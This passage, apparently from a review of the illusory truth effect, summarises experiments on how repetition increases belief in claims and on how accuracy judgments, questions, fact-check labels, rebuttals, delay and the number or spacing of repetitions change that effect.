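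A second experiment, with 239 other moderators, added a group that rated accuracy from the start. Among moderators who had first rated how interesting the headlines were, repetition raised accuracy ratings of false headlines by about 0.09 points on a six-point scale. This rise did not occur among those who had first rated accuracy. Lin and colleagues found the same pattern in general samples of 997 people in India and 1,184 in the Philippines. People in these samples who had first rated accuracy rated repeated false headlines slightly lower than new ones, by 0.03 points in India and 0.05 in the Philippines, though only the Philippine figure was clearly different from zero.

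Lin and colleagues suggest that companies could occasionally ask moderators to judge the accuracy of what they see. But their participants judged every headline in the first phase, so it is unclear how much occasional questions would help with the posts moderators aren't asked to judge.

### Claims that nobody could check from memory

Several experiments suggest that focusing on accuracy works even when people have no relevant knowledge, which would mean it doesn't work only by bringing knowledge to mind.

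Nadarevic and Erdfelder (2014), in *Initial judgment task and delay of the final validity-rating task*, had people judge the truth of statements on first reading and again later. The researchers were surprised to find no illusory truth effect after ten minutes. The effect did appear after a week, and also when people did a different task on first reading. Brashier and colleagues describe the statements as ambiguous, so knowledge is unlikely to have protected anyone.

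*The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust* (Raoul Bell and colleagues, 2025) provides an even clearer case, from two experiments with claims about invented brands. Participants saw 60 claims, some labelled as advertising, some as results of scientific studies, and some unlabelled. After about a minute of arithmetic, they rated the truth of these claims and 60 new ones.

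In the first experiment, 527 people only read the claims at first, and repetition clearly made the claims seem truer. In the second, 519 people rated the truth of each claim when they first saw it, and repetition had no reliable effect, although the sample was large enough to detect even a fairly small one. Bell and colleagues ran these as separate experiments, so they did not randomly assign people to read or to judge. But they recruited both samples from the same panel and used the same materials, so differences between the participants are unlikely to explain the result.

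Bell and colleagues used the advertising labels to test one explanation for why judging truth helps. In most earlier experiments, half of the statements in the exposure phase were true. People who judged each one might have noticed that the list was unreliable and concluded that having seen a statement before was no sign that it was true. If so, they should trust repeated claims less after a list of mostly advertising than after a list of mostly scientific studies. Bell and colleagues varied the share of advertising from 20% to 60% and found no reliable difference (p = 0.117).

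The meta-analysis also suggests that focusing on accuracy helps with unfamiliar claims. Ye and colleagues grouped the effect sizes by what participants did in the exposure phase.

| First task | Effect (g) | 95% confidence interval | Effect sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging truth | 0.10 | −0.03 to 0.23 | 78 |
| Unrelated task, such as rating interest | 0.42 | 0.34 to 0.50 | 213 |
| Passive reading or listening | 0.47 | 0.34 to 0.60 | 73 |

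These averages don't account for other differences between the studies, but the gap remained when the team adjusted for them. Passive reading and unrelated tasks did not differ reliably, so judging truth seems to matter, rather than simply having a task to do.

Judging truth probably also reduces the effect for unfamiliar statements, at least for a while. Most of these studies used obscure trivia, so if judging truth helped only people who already knew the answer, the average in the top row should be close to the others, but it is 0.10. The unknown falsehoods in Brashier and colleagues' last two experiments seem to be the exception, with effects between 0.43 and 0.49 after truth ratings.

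### Reading a claim as a question

People may be protected even if they don't give a verdict on the claim. The experiment with questions mentioned in the last section was one of three in *“Questioning” the truth effect* (Mattavelli, Bianchi and Motterlini, 2025). Participants read claims either as statements, such as "The largest lithium deposits in the world are located in Bolivia", or as questions. They didn't have to answer the questions during the exposure phase, and few would have known the answers.

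In the main experiment, the effect of repetition was d = 1.04 for statements and 0.31 for questions, including questions that were reworded as statements for the test. In another experiment, 235 people saw a mixture of the two forms, and the effect was 0.31 for statements and 0.16 for questions. The effect for statements was much smaller than in the main experiment, possibly because the questions made people doubt everything on the list. But the researchers also showed each sentence for longer and asked people how certain they were, so the comparison between experiments is only rough.

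An earlier experiment by Calvillo and Harris found no illusory truth effect for headlines that people first read as questions. Mattavelli and colleagues point out that it compared repeated questions with new statements, so it could not separate the effect of repetition from the effect of wording. Their own experiments avoided this problem and found a small effect. They therefore caution that fact-checkers who phrase a false claim as a question in a headline, without clearly labelling it false, may still make it somewhat more believable.

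### Why judging a claim first helps

Brashier and colleagues think that rating a claim's truth brings relevant knowledge to mind. A reader who thinks of the cheetah on first seeing the leopard claim will probably think of it again on the second reading, and can then ignore how easy the sentence is to process. This explains why the initial rating helped most with claims people knew to be false in their experiments. It would also suggest that people do not always rely on ease of processing before knowledge, and that which they use first may depend on whether the knowledge has recently come to mind.

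Some of this benefit seems to have spread to new statements. In the third experiment, people who had rated truth first gave new known falsehoods an average rating of 2.44, compared with 2.66 in the other group, while the two groups rated new unknown falsehoods about the same. Judging truth may have put people in the habit of consulting what they knew. Two days later, the gap for new known falsehoods had shrunk to 0.06 points, but the gap for repeated ones was still 0.35. These figures are rough because the groups had only about 45 people each, but they suggest that the lasting benefit was limited to the statements people had checked.

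Activated knowledge can't explain the results for invented brands, because there was no knowledge to activate. It is also unlikely that judging truth simply makes people more doubtful, because that should lower ratings of new statements too, and those changed little in most of the experiments. In Calvillo and Smelter's larger experiment, new false headlines scored slightly higher after truth ratings (2.17 against 2.07).

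Doubt about the particular claims is a more plausible explanation. If people first read a claim as something that may or may not be true, seeing it again gives them less reason to believe it. This would explain why questions help even when nobody answers them. Mattavelli and colleagues found that questions lowered the ratings of repeated sentences but not of new ones in their first two experiments. Repetition also sped up responses to questions about as much as responses to statements. The questions therefore don't seem to have made repeated sentences harder to process, but to have changed how people interpreted that ease. Falsity warnings before the exposure phase may work in a similar way.

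Another possible explanation is that people remember their first answer and give it again. Someone who rates an unfamiliar claim 4 out of 6, remembers this ten minutes later and answers 4 again will show no effect of repetition, whatever they know. If people did this for only three quarters of the statements, and repetition had its usual effect on the rest, the average effect would fall from 0.42 to about 0.10, which is what the meta-analysis found.

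To keep participants from repeating their earlier ratings, Brashier and colleagues told them not to worry about matching those ratings. Calvillo and Smelter changed from a six-point scale to a four-point one so that nobody could copy a number directly. Neither measure stops people from remembering that they had thought a claim was false. Bell and colleagues propose that people store a "true" or "false" tag with each claim they judge and sometimes retrieve it later.

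Their evidence for such tags is thin. People who had judged the claims' truth on first reading later gave slightly lower ratings to those that had been labelled as advertising (p = 0.033), as expected if they remembered doubting them. Among people who had only read the claims, the difference just missed significance (p = 0.052). The effect was tiny in both experiments, and the results give little reason to think that the labels worked differently in the two.

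People's memory of their earlier answers cannot fully explain the benefit of judging truth on first reading. If people only repeated those answers, they would rate repeated falsehoods the same as new ones on average, but the Philippine participants rated them as less true. According to Ye and colleagues, the benefit also remains after accounting for how well people remember the statements, although remembering a statement is not the same as remembering what one thought of it.

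Several of these processes probably contribute. Remembered answers and doubt can each explain why focusing on accuracy helps with unfamiliar claims over a few minutes. The larger benefit for known falsehoods suggests that people also use their knowledge, although they may just remember a confident "false" better than a hesitant guess.

Remembering a correct verdict is useful outside the laboratory, but someone who first judges an unfamiliar falsehood to be true may go on believing it for that reason. In Brashier and colleagues' third experiment, new unknown falsehoods averaged 3.87 after truth ratings, on the "true" side of the scale. People who make this mistake need information they don't have. Warren (2019), in *When false claims are repeated, we start to believe they are true*, raises the question of whether looking a claim up on first reading would protect them, but these experiments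 did not test that.

### How long the protection lasts

Published accounts seem to disagree about how quickly the benefit fades. Ye and colleagues write that it disappears after about two days, citing Brashier and colleagues and Nadarevic and Erdfelder's 2025 paper, *On the relationship between recognition judgments and truth judgments*. But Brashier and colleagues' fourth experiment found that the benefit remained after two days for known falsehoods. In Nadarevic and Erdfelder's 2014 experiments, the illusory truth effect was back after a week.

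Separating the results by delay and by what people knew resolves most of the conflict between them. The table shows whether repetition still made claims seem truer when people had judged their truth on first reading.

| Type of claim | Within minutes | After two days | After a week or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known falsehoods | No (Brashier and colleagues) | No (Brashier and colleagues) | Unclear |
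| Unfamiliar claims | No (Nadarevic and Erdfelder; Bell and colleagues); yes (Brashier and colleagues) | Yes (Brashier and colleagues) | Yes (Nadarevic and Erdfelder) |

The original 1977 experiment belongs in the bottom right corner too, because its participants judged truth in every session, two weeks apart.

The effect probably returns after a week because the protection from checking fades, not because repetition becomes more powerful with time. In both studies in *Is it all about the feeling?* (Stump, Rummel and Voss, 2022), the illusory truth effect was larger after ten minutes than after a week. People forget what they thought of an obscure claim within days, though they still remember well-known facts, such as that the cheetah is the fastest land animal.

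The real disagreement is about unfamiliar claims judged again within minutes, where only Brashier and colleagues found an effect. Their participants judged 100 statements in the exposure phase, compared with 60 in Bell and colleagues' experiment, and were told not to worry about matching their earlier ratings. Both differences would make people less likely to repeat their first answers. They may explain why Brashier and colleagues still found an effect, but nobody has varied these features within one experiment.

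Questions may also lose their advantage over time. Mattavelli and colleagues tested people in a single session, and they cite research showing that people can later misremember a question as a statement. For known falsehoods, a test after several weeks would help distinguish between two explanations for the protection. If people rely on remembering their earlier verdicts, the effect of repetition should return as they forget those verdicts. If judging a claim once makes the right answer easier to find, the protection should last much longer.

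## What happens when a repeated claim is labelled false or rebutted?

People who judge an unfamiliar claim for themselves may get it wrong, and they tend to forget their judgment within a week. A label or rebuttal gives them the right answer, so it should help those who don't know it. But a correction usually has to restate the claim. Someone who reads that the capybara is not the largest marsupial gains a reason to disbelieve the claim and also becomes more familiar with it.

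Whether the correction or the repetition has more influence depends largely on what the reader remembers later. Someone who remembers the correction will probably reject the claim, while someone who remembers only the claim may accept it because it seems familiar. In most experiments, corrections reduced belief in false claims, though some labels barely weakened the effect of repetition.

Researchers use the term "veracity cue" for any sign that a particular statement is true or false, such as a label, feedback, or a source that people know to be unreliable. Unlike a general warning that some claims are false, a veracity cue indicates which ones.

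### Remembering a claim but not its source

Begg, Anas and Farinacci (1992), in *Dissociation of processes in belief*, tested whether people discount what they have heard from liars. *Prior Exposure Increases Perceived Accuracy of Fake News* (Pennycook, Cannon and Rand, 2018) describes the method. Each statement in the exposure phase came from someone with a male or female name, and the researchers told participants that all the men, or all the women, were lying. Participants then rated old and new statements without names, and they rated even the liars' statements as truer than new ones.

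This design can separate memory for the source from familiarity. Both make people more likely to judge an honest person's statement true. When the statement came from a liar, remembering the source makes people more likely to judge it false, but familiarity still makes them more likely to judge it true.

Let $R$ be the probability that a person remembers the source, and $F$ the probability that familiarity leads them to answer "true" when they don't. Then

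$$P(\text{true} \mid \text{honest source}) = R + (1-R)F$$

$$P(\text{true} \mid \text{liar}) = (1-R)F$$

The difference between the two rates is $R$, and the second equation then gives $F$. Suppose that people accept 70% of the honest sources' statements and 50% of the liars'. Then $R$ is 0.20 and $F$ is about 0.63. If the same people accept 45% of new statements, they believe the liars' statements more often than new ones, even though they reject a liar's statement whenever they remember where it came from. In this example, they would have to remember the source of more than 28% of the statements to believe the liars' statements less often than new ones.

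The equations also show why a correction might stop working. If people remember the source 60% of the time just after reading, they accept 25% of the liars' statements. If they later remember it only 10% of the time and familiarity stays the same, they accept 56%.

This method, called process dissociation, assumes that people remember honest and dishonest sources equally well. Henkel and Mattson (2011) found some support for this in *Reading is believing*. In five experiments, students read statements from one reliable and one unreliable source, and the source's reliability did not affect how well they remembered where a statement came from.

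Students in these experiments also rated statements they had read several times as more valid than statements they had read once or not at all, even when the source was unreliable. This happened after various delays, whether they learned about the source before or after reading. Repetition improved their memory for the source, which should have helped them discount the unreliable one. But the effect appeared even when students remembered little about the statements or their source, so the better memory was probably not enough to offset the added familiarity.

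### Advice at the time of judgement

Repetition affects people's judgments even when they have good advice in front of them, which suggests that forgetting is not the whole problem. In *Experiential fluency and declarative advice jointly inform judgments of truth*, Unkelbach and Greifeneder (2018) studied how people combine such advice with ease of processing. They found that repetition and advice had additive effects, meaning that repetition raised truth ratings by about the same amount whatever the advice was. For example, advice that a statement is false might lower its rating from 3.5 to 2.5 on a six-point scale, and repetition might then raise it to 2.8, which would still leave people much better off than without the advice.

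Nadarevic and colleagues (2020), in *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings*, also found that people use both a source's credibility and their own familiarity with a statement to judge whether it is true. In the first experiment, statements came from an expert, a layperson or an unknown source, and some appeared with pictures that provided no evidence. Participants took the source into account but ignored the pictures, although pictures probably make a statement easier to process. When the second experiment added repetition, participants considered the source's credibility but also tended to believe what they had seen before and to distrust information that differed from it. The researchers suggest that a statement may need to feel fairly easy to process before that ease influences people who know the source, and repetition is one of the strongest ways to produce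 this feeling.

Process dissociation also assumes that people who remember a statement's source judge the statement by its source alone, which is hard to reconcile with these findings. They fit better with the idea that people form a single impression of how true a statement is, which both the source and repetition can shift. Someone might then remember that a liar made a statement and still find it slightly more believable for having heard it. If so, the gap between judgments of statements from honest and dishonest sources would underestimate how often people remember the source.

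### Repeated labels and older adults

The 2005 article *How Warnings about False Claims Become Recommendations*, by Skurnik, Yoon and colleagues, is the best-known evidence that corrections can do harm. In the first experiment, 32 adults aged 18 to 25 and 32 aged 71 to 86 read health claims such as "Aspirin destroys tooth enamel", each followed by the word "true" or "false". Participants saw half of the claims and their labels once and the other half three times. After 30 minutes or three days, they classified each claim as "true", "false" or "new".

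The table shows how often participants answered "true" for claims the researchers had labelled false.

| Age group | Delay | Labelled once | Labelled three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older adults | 30 minutes | 28% | 17% |
| Older adults | Three days | 28% | 40% |
| Younger adults | Three days | 24% | 14% |

Repeatedly labelling a claim false helped older adults when they were tested half an hour later, but after three days it made them more likely to call the claim true. Younger adults benefited from the repeated labels after both delays.

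Skurnik and colleagues say this happens because memory for context, such as a claim's source or label, declines with age, while the sense of familiarity changes little. Older adults had clearly taken in the labels, because repeating them helped at first, but they seem to have forgotten them within three days. The result also counts against Gilbert's proposal that disbelieving a claim takes an extra step. If repeating the labels makes people more likely to take that step, it should not make them more likely to believe the claim three days later.

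This result rests on little data. Only about 16 older adults took the test after three days, and each had seen nine claims of each type, so the rise from 28% to 40% is about one extra mistake per person. The test also measured memory for the labels at least as much as belief. For ethical reasons, the researchers used only claims that medical websites supported, so even the claims labelled false were actually true, and a participant who called one "true" did not necessarily hold a false belief. Prior knowledge doesn't explain the rise, however, because the researchers rotated the claims between conditions.

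The experiment compared three labels with one and had no group that read the claims without labels, so it cannot show that labelling a claim false is worse than leaving it uncorrected.

A second experiment, with 51 younger and 31 older adults, tested what happens when a correction comes late. Some participants saw a claim twice with question marks in place of a label, and saw it labelled "false" only the third time. Twenty minutes later, older adults called 35% of these false claims true, compared with 24% of false claims they had seen only once, with a label. Younger adults also made more mistakes about the claims they had seen three times, but they were not especially likely to call false ones true. This is good evidence that a claim is harder to correct once it is familiar. It doesn't show that the correction itself increased belief, because the older adults had also read the claim twice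 without a correction.

Older adults may be slightly more susceptible to repetition in ordinary news, too. Lyons (2023) analysed three nationally representative American surveys in which people rated real political headlines and saw half of them again about two weeks later. The effect of having seen a headline before increased with age and was strongest in people over 60, but the differences between age groups were quite small.

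This is compatible with Brashier's finding that older adults resisted repeated claims they knew to be false, because older people can have well-organised general knowledge and still forget which label appeared beside a claim. If this is what happens, a correction that explains why a claim is false should help them more than the word "false" alone, because they may retain the explanation as general knowledge after forgetting when they read it.

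### "Disputed" tags on news headlines

Participants in the 1992 experiment had to remember whether a man or a woman had made each statement and then work out whether that person was lying. A label on the claim itself should be easier to use. Pennycook and colleagues tested such a label, "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers", which Facebook used in its first major effort against fake news.

In one experiment, 949 people saw six real and six fake headlines in the format of Facebook posts and said whether they would share them. About half of the participants saw the tag on every fake headline. After about a minute of other questions, everyone used a four-point scale to rate the accuracy of these 12 headlines and 12 new ones, all shown without tags.

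Participants noticed the tags. They were willing to share 24% of the tagged fake headlines, compared with 35% of the same headlines without tags. But repetition made fake headlines seem more accurate in both groups (d = 0.23 with tags and 0.26 without).

Another experiment, with 940 people, added a follow-up session a week later. Its main analysis left out headlines that participants already knew. The table shows the average accuracy ratings for fake headlines. In the follow-up, the repeated headlines are those that participants had seen twice in the first session. The tagged group had seen them with the tag on one of those two occasions.

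| Experiment | Tag on first viewing | New headlines | Repeated headlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | No | 1.69 | 1.83 |
| First | Yes | 1.61 | 1.71 |
| Second | No | 1.58 | 1.71 |
| Second | Yes | 1.55 | 1.63 |
| Second, a week later | No | 1.61 | 1.73 |
| Second, a week later | Yes | 1.60 | 1.67 |

Pennycook and colleagues concluded that the tags did not significantly reduce the effect of repetition. In the table, however, repetition raised ratings by 0.12 to 0.14 points without tags and by only 0.07 to 0.10 points with them. None of these reductions was statistically significant by itself, and the follow-up used some of the same people, so it isn't an independent test. Still, the results are compatible with tags reducing the effect by about a third.

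Another analysis of the second experiment supports this more optimistic reading. When the researchers included headlines that participants already knew, as they had originally planned for their main analysis, the effect was d = 0.24 without tags and 0.06 with them. This difference was statistically significant (p = 0.005), and the effect with tags was not reliably different from zero. The researchers suggest that people remembered the tag more easily when they already knew the headline. If so, tags may work best on stories that are already widely known.

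The label's wording may also matter. "Disputed" means only that someone disagrees with a story, which readers may expect of any political news. Ye and colleagues contrast these results with an earlier experiment in which more explicit labels, such as "false", eliminated the effect of repetition.

### How different veracity cues compare

Veracity cues appear more effective in the 2026 meta-analysis than in the experiments on tags. Ye and colleagues pooled 40 effect sizes for statements that came with some sign that they were false, and found an illusory truth effect of g = −0.18 (95% CI −0.33 to −0.03). On average, people rated these repeated statements as less true than new ones. The effect was 0.43 for statements with no cue and 0.70 for statements with a sign that they were true.

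Exploratory estimates suggest that some types of cue worked much better than others.

| Sign that a statement is false | Estimate (g) | 95% confidence interval | Effect sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback after the whole list | −1.12 | −1.51 to −0.73 | 7 |
| Feedback after each statement | −0.91 | −1.44 to −0.39 | 2 |
| Unreliable source | −0.73 | −0.95 to −0.50 | 16 |
| Qualifier, such as "It is unlikely that…" | −0.57 | −0.87 to −0.29 | 7 |
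| Label | 0.04 | −0.29 to 0.38 | 5 |

The figures in the table seem to be changes relative to statements without a cue, rather than sizes of the illusory truth effect itself, as the −0.18 is. Weighted by the number of effect sizes, they average about −0.68, which is far from −0.18 but very close to −0.66, the adjusted difference that the team found between false cues and no cues. On this reading, labels made no difference on average, while delayed feedback turned an effect of 0.43 into one of about −0.7. If the figures were sizes of the effect itself, labels would have removed it almost completely.

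The ranking is still very uncertain. It is based on only two effect sizes for immediate feedback and five for labels, which is not many, especially if the wording of the label matters. The advantage of delayed feedback over qualifiers was statistically significant (p = 0.029), but the experiments also differed in their statements, delays and tasks. Feedback may have worked better because people paid more attention to it. The experiments with feedback may also have tested people sooner, while they still remembered it.

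The overall reversal may not last, either. About three quarters of the effect sizes in the meta-analysis came from tests within a day of the exposure phase, when people are likely to remember a cue. The team also excluded experiments in which people saw a statement more than once before the test, as in parts of the work by Henkel and Mattson and by Skurnik and colleagues. The pooled estimate therefore leaves out some of the conditions in which familiarity is most likely to outlast the memory of a correction.

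The 16 effect sizes for unreliable sources also show a much larger benefit from repetition than the 1992 experiment would suggest. This could be because people remembered the source at different rates. In the worked example above, people believe a liar's statement more than a new one if they remember the source 20% of the time, but less if they remember it 40% of the time. A modest difference in memory between two experiments can therefore determine whether a repeated, discredited claim seems more or less true than a new one.

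### Do rebuttals backfire?

In the 2000s, results like those of Skurnik and colleagues raised a broader worry that rebutting a claim might increase belief in it. Psychologists call such an increase the familiarity backfire effect. If it were common, fact-checkers would do better to state the truth without mentioning the false claim.

A rebuttal backfires if it leaves people believing a false claim more than they would have without it. Testing for this means comparing readers who had already seen the claim with people who saw it but no rebuttal, and readers who first met the claim in the rebuttal with people who never saw it. The same rebuttal could easily reduce belief in the first group of readers and still increase it in the second.

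In the first headline experiment, fake headlines that participants had already seen with a tag scored 1.71, compared with 1.83 for those they had seen without one, so a tag helps people who are going to see the headline anyway. But new fake headlines scored only 1.61 in the tagged group, so people believed a tagged headline slightly more than if they had never seen it. Pennycook and colleagues estimated that the tag's benefit was about equal to the harm of one earlier viewing, and they found no meaningful backfire.

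A full rebuttal gives people more to remember than a label does. In 2017, Swire, Ecker and Lewandowsky had people rate their belief in a mixture of facts and common myths, read explanations of which were true, and rate them again up to three weeks later. The explanations greatly reduced belief in the myths. Some of that belief returned over time, particularly among people over 65, but it did not rise above its original level. More detailed explanations had longer-lasting effects.

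Swire and colleagues nevertheless concluded that familiarity helps false beliefs survive correction. The review *Distractions, analytical thinking and falling for fake news* cites their work as evidence that familiarity contributes to the continued influence effect, in which people keep relying on misinformation after learning that it is false. This is a weaker claim than saying that rebuttals backfire by strengthening false beliefs. A rebuttal can leave some belief in place and become less effective within weeks, but still be better than no rebuttal.

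A rebuttal may even be less effective if it leaves out the false claim. In another set of experiments from 2017, Ecker, Hogan and Lewandowsky found that corrections reduced people's reliance on misinformation more if the corrections repeated it. A likely reason is that readers who see the claim and the correction together notice that the two conflict and know which of their beliefs to change.

These experiments mostly tested people who had already heard the claim. A rebuttal should be most likely to backfire among people who had never heard it, since the rebuttal is then their only source of familiarity. In later experiments with unfamiliar false claims, people who had read only a correction a week earlier generally relied on the claim no more than people who had seen neither the claim nor the correction, although results varied between experiments.

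By 2026, Ye and colleagues thought the fear that debunking would backfire was less warranted than researchers had once believed. Their own estimates do not test this directly, because they left such interventions out, but the later experiments support it. No one has shown that the early results for older adults are wrong, and the later finding that older people lose the benefit of a correction faster partly agrees with them. The early results are a reason to explain why a claim is false and to remind people of the explanation, since a bare label is easy to forget.

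## How do the number, timing and source of repetitions matter?

In most experiments on the illusory truth effect, people read a claim once before they judge it. Some false claims are repeated far more often. According to a count cited by Hassan and Barber, Donald Trump said 86 times that construction of a wall on the Mexican border had already begun.

Further repetitions make a claim seem even truer, but each adds less than the one before. The effect shrinks over weeks, though researchers can still measure it after a month. It seems to matter little whether one person or several people repeat a claim, at least when other material separates the repetitions. But readers may notice repetition within a single article or campaign and suspect that someone is trying to persuade them.

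### How belief grows with each repetition

Hassan and Barber ran two experiments in which participants spent about an hour rating how interesting trivia statements were. Some statements appeared once, while others appeared up to 9 times in the first experiment and up to 27 times in the second. A week later, participants rated the truth of these statements and of new ones on a six-point scale.

Ratings rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of encounters. On a logarithmic curve, every doubling adds the same amount. If a person saw a statement $n$ times in the exposure phase, then rating it a week later is encounter number $n+1$. Fitting a curve to the average ratings from the first experiment gives approximately

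$$\text{rating} \approx 3.89 + 0.24 \times \log_2(n+1)$$

On this curve, the second encounter adds 0.24 points, the next two together add another 0.24, and the next four together add 0.24 again. The tenth adds only about 0.04.

The table compares the average ratings with the best-fitting logarithmic curve for each experiment.

| Times seen before the test | First experiment | Curve | Second experiment | Curve |
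|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.76 | 3.89 | 3.64 | 3.84 |
| 1 | 4.27 | 4.13 | 4.26 | 4.07 |
| 3 | 4.51 | 4.37 | – | – |
| 5 | 4.49 | 4.51 | – | – |
| 7 | 4.49 | 4.61 | – | – |
| 9 | 4.69 | 4.69 | 4.78 | 4.60 |
| 18 | – | – | 4.72 | 4.82 |
| 27 | – | – | 4.87 | 4.95 |

The largest gain came from the second encounter, which raised ratings by 0.51 points in the first experiment and 0.62 in the second. The logarithmic curves predict gains of only 0.24 and 0.23. Later gains were smaller than predicted. Between 9 and 27 exposures, ratings rose by only 0.09 points, while the curve rises by 0.34. Hassan and Barber showed that a logarithmic curve fits better than a straight line, but they did not compare it with other curves that flatten out. Their data suggest that belief levels off even faster than a logarithm. Perhaps the effect depends more on whether a statement seems old or new than on exactly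 how familiar it is.

Hassan and Barber found no statistically significant gains in belief beyond nine exposures, although they point out that a logarithmic curve has no upper limit, so belief could in theory keep rising. In the simplified version of Orchinik and colleagues' model, if a source is twice as likely to make a true claim as a false one, hearing a claim 27 times should multiply the odds that it is true by more than a hundred million. People's average rating was 4.87 out of 6, which is far from certain and suggests that they don't treat every repetition as fresh evidence.

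The exact shape of the curve is uncertain because the samples were small. The analyses covered 51 and 57 people, just over half of those who had completed the first session. The sessions were also long and dull, with 250 statements to rate in the first experiment and 440 in the second, so participants may have paid little attention to the later repetitions.

An older experiment by Arkes and colleagues seemed to show that only the first repetition matters. Participants judged the truth of statements in six sessions, and their ratings did not rise reliably after the second. Hassan and Barber think the later gains were too small for the experiment to detect. Another possible reason is that judging truth in every session made participants focus on accuracy from the start.

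### Text messages over two weeks

In *The effects of repetition on belief in naturalistic settings*, Fazio, Pillai and Patel moved the exposure phase out of the laboratory by sending people in the United States five text messages a day for 15 days. Each message contained a trivia statement and a question about how interesting it was. On the 16th day, 435 participants rated the truth of ten key statements. Counting this final survey, they had seen each one 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 times.

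Repetition again raised ratings along a roughly logarithmic curve, by similar amounts for true and false statements. The article describes the slope in two slightly different ways, which imply a rise of either 0.7 or 1.0 points on a six-point scale from one view to sixteen. The researchers had told participants in advance that some of the texts would be false, so this warning did not prevent the effect. It may have reduced it, but the study had no unwarned group for comparison.

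The fluency account and the referential theory both explain why repetition makes a claim seem truer, but neither specifies how much truer each repetition should make it seem. Fazio and colleagues tried to predict the size of these increases with MINERVA 2, a computer model of memory from the 1980s.

The model stores an imperfect copy of a statement each time a person reads it. When the person later judges a statement, the model compares it with all the stored copies, cubes each similarity score and adds the results to measure the statement's familiarity. Fazio and colleagues converted this familiarity into a truth rating by comparing it with that of the other statements in the test.

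If each copy matches 60% of a statement's features, it adds 0.6³, or about 0.22, to the statement's familiarity, so fifteen copies add fifteen times as much as one. This version of the model could not reproduce the flattening curve. A second version, which stored poorer copies of statements that were already familiar, matched the data much better. A copy that matches only 30% of the features adds 0.027, an eighth as much as one that matches 60%.

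One interpretation is that people pay less attention to a text message the tenth time they read it. But the researchers designed the second version so that later repetitions would count for less, and they acknowledge that other mechanisms could produce the same pattern. People might take in every message equally well but give less weight to each additional bit of familiarity. Hassan and Barber suggest instead that each repetition makes reading easier by a smaller amount, based on how nerve cells respond less and less to a repeated stimulus.

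### How quickly the effect fades

The best evidence on delay comes from *The Trajectory of Truth* (Henderson, Simons and Barr, 2021), which followed the same people for a month. A journal reviewed and accepted the study plan before the researchers collected the data. Participants in the United Kingdom sorted 64 obscure trivia statements by topic. They then rated the truth of 16 of these and 16 new ones on a seven-point scale, and rated different sets of old and new statements a day, a week and a month later. The analyses covered 567 people, of whom 507 completed every stage.

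| Delay | Repeated statements | New statements | Difference | Participants who rated repeated statements higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.80 | 4.12 | 0.68 | 75% |
| One day | 4.53 | 4.14 | 0.39 | 72% |
| One week | 4.41 | 4.14 | 0.27 | 71% |
| One month | 4.28 | 4.14 | 0.14 | 61% |

The effect shrank by more than 40% within a day and then faded more slowly. It was still statistically reliable after a month, even though participants had read each statement only once. Ratings of new statements hardly changed, so participants did not become more sceptical in general.

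Henderson and colleagues found that the effect was strongest straight after the exposure phase and shrank with delay, which counts against two ideas about delay. If the effect arose mainly because people remember a claim but forget where they read it, it should grow as they forget the source. If people discounted ease whenever they knew a statement was a repeat, the effect should be weakest straight after exposure, when the repetition is most obvious. Either process could still occur to some extent, but fading familiarity seems to matter more.

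Everyone took the tests in the same order, so practice or guesses about the experiment's purpose may have changed participants' responses in later sessions. This probably doesn't explain the whole decline. Henderson and colleagues cite an experiment by Silva, Garcia-Marques and Reber that tested separate groups and also found a smaller effect after a week than after a few minutes. Stump, Voss and Rummel (2024), in *The illusory certainty*, likewise found that repetition had less influence as the interval grew.

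The meta-analyses are less clear. Dechêne and colleagues found almost the same average effect whether the test was on the same day (0.48), within a week (0.43) or later (0.48). In the newer analysis by Ye and colleagues, the averages were 0.46 with no delay, 0.33 later the same day, 0.36 within a week and 0.25 after more than a week. When the team adjusted for other features of the studies, the only reliable difference was a larger effect within the following week than later the same day.

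A likely reason the findings conflict is that delay has opposite effects in different kinds of experiment. The effect of repetition shrinks with time when people first read the statements for some other purpose, but when they judge truth on first reading, it is small or absent if the statements are repeated within minutes and can return after a week, as Nadarevic and Erdfelder found. Averaging results from the two kinds of experiment could hide both trends.

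The older meta-analysis provides some support for this explanation. On its within-items measure, for which people rate truth on first reading, the effect was 0.25 on the same day and 0.44 after longer delays, but the difference was not statistically significant. Ye and colleagues also suspect that the effect of delay depends on the first task, but they had too few studies of each combination to test this.

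How quickly the effect fades also seems to vary between experiments. After a week, a single exposure raised ratings by more than half a point in Hassan and Barber's experiments, but by only 0.27 points in *The Trajectory of Truth*, which used a slightly longer scale. Differences in the statements or the first task may explain this. More repetition also produces a larger initial effect, and a week after seeing statements nine times, Hassan and Barber's participants still rated them about a point higher than new ones.

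### Spacing the repetitions

People generally remember material better if they study it on several occasions than if they study it all at once, so repetitions might increase belief more if they are spread out. Hassan and Barber expected this, partly because nerve cells' response to a stimulus fades more slowly when its repetitions are further apart. They mention preliminary results from their laboratory that supported this expectation, but they could not test it in their two published experiments because they showed the statements in a random order that they did not record.

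In the text-message experiment, some statements arrived on consecutive days just before the final survey, while others arrived the same number of times at even intervals over the two weeks. The schedule made no reliable difference to truth ratings.

Spacing may still matter, because participants had also seen the closely spaced statements more recently on average. One statement appeared eight times on consecutive days from day 9, and another appeared eight times on alternate days from day 2. Wider spacing might have made the second statement more believable, while more recent exposure made the first more believable. Even the closely spaced messages were a day apart, so the experiment didn't test the effect of hearing a claim several times in an hour.

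### The same claim in different words

People often see a repeated claim in different words, and rewording does not remove the effect of repetition. Ye and colleagues found an average effect of g = 0.63 for paraphrases, based on 16 effect sizes, and 0.36 for verbatim repetition, based on 350. This is not good evidence that rewording makes the effect stronger, because the difference was not reliable (p = 0.237) and the confidence interval for paraphrases was wide (0.35 to 0.91).

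Pillai and Fazio made a more direct comparison in *Repeated by Many Versus Repeated by One*. They collected four real headlines about each of 36 news events. For example, two headlines about the same event were "'Cocaine bananas' accidentally shipped to grocers in bungled drug deal" and "Cocaine found in banana shipment part of drug deal gone bad". For some events, participants saw the same headline three times before rating it, and for others they saw three different headlines and then rated the fourth.

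The researchers expected verbatim repetition to have more influence, because it makes a sentence's words easier to recognise as well as its meaning easier to grasp. But the 262 participants rated both kinds of repeated headline similarly, and higher than new ones. This suggests that ease of understanding a claim matters more than ease of reading particular words. The referential theory also predicts this result.

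### One voice or several

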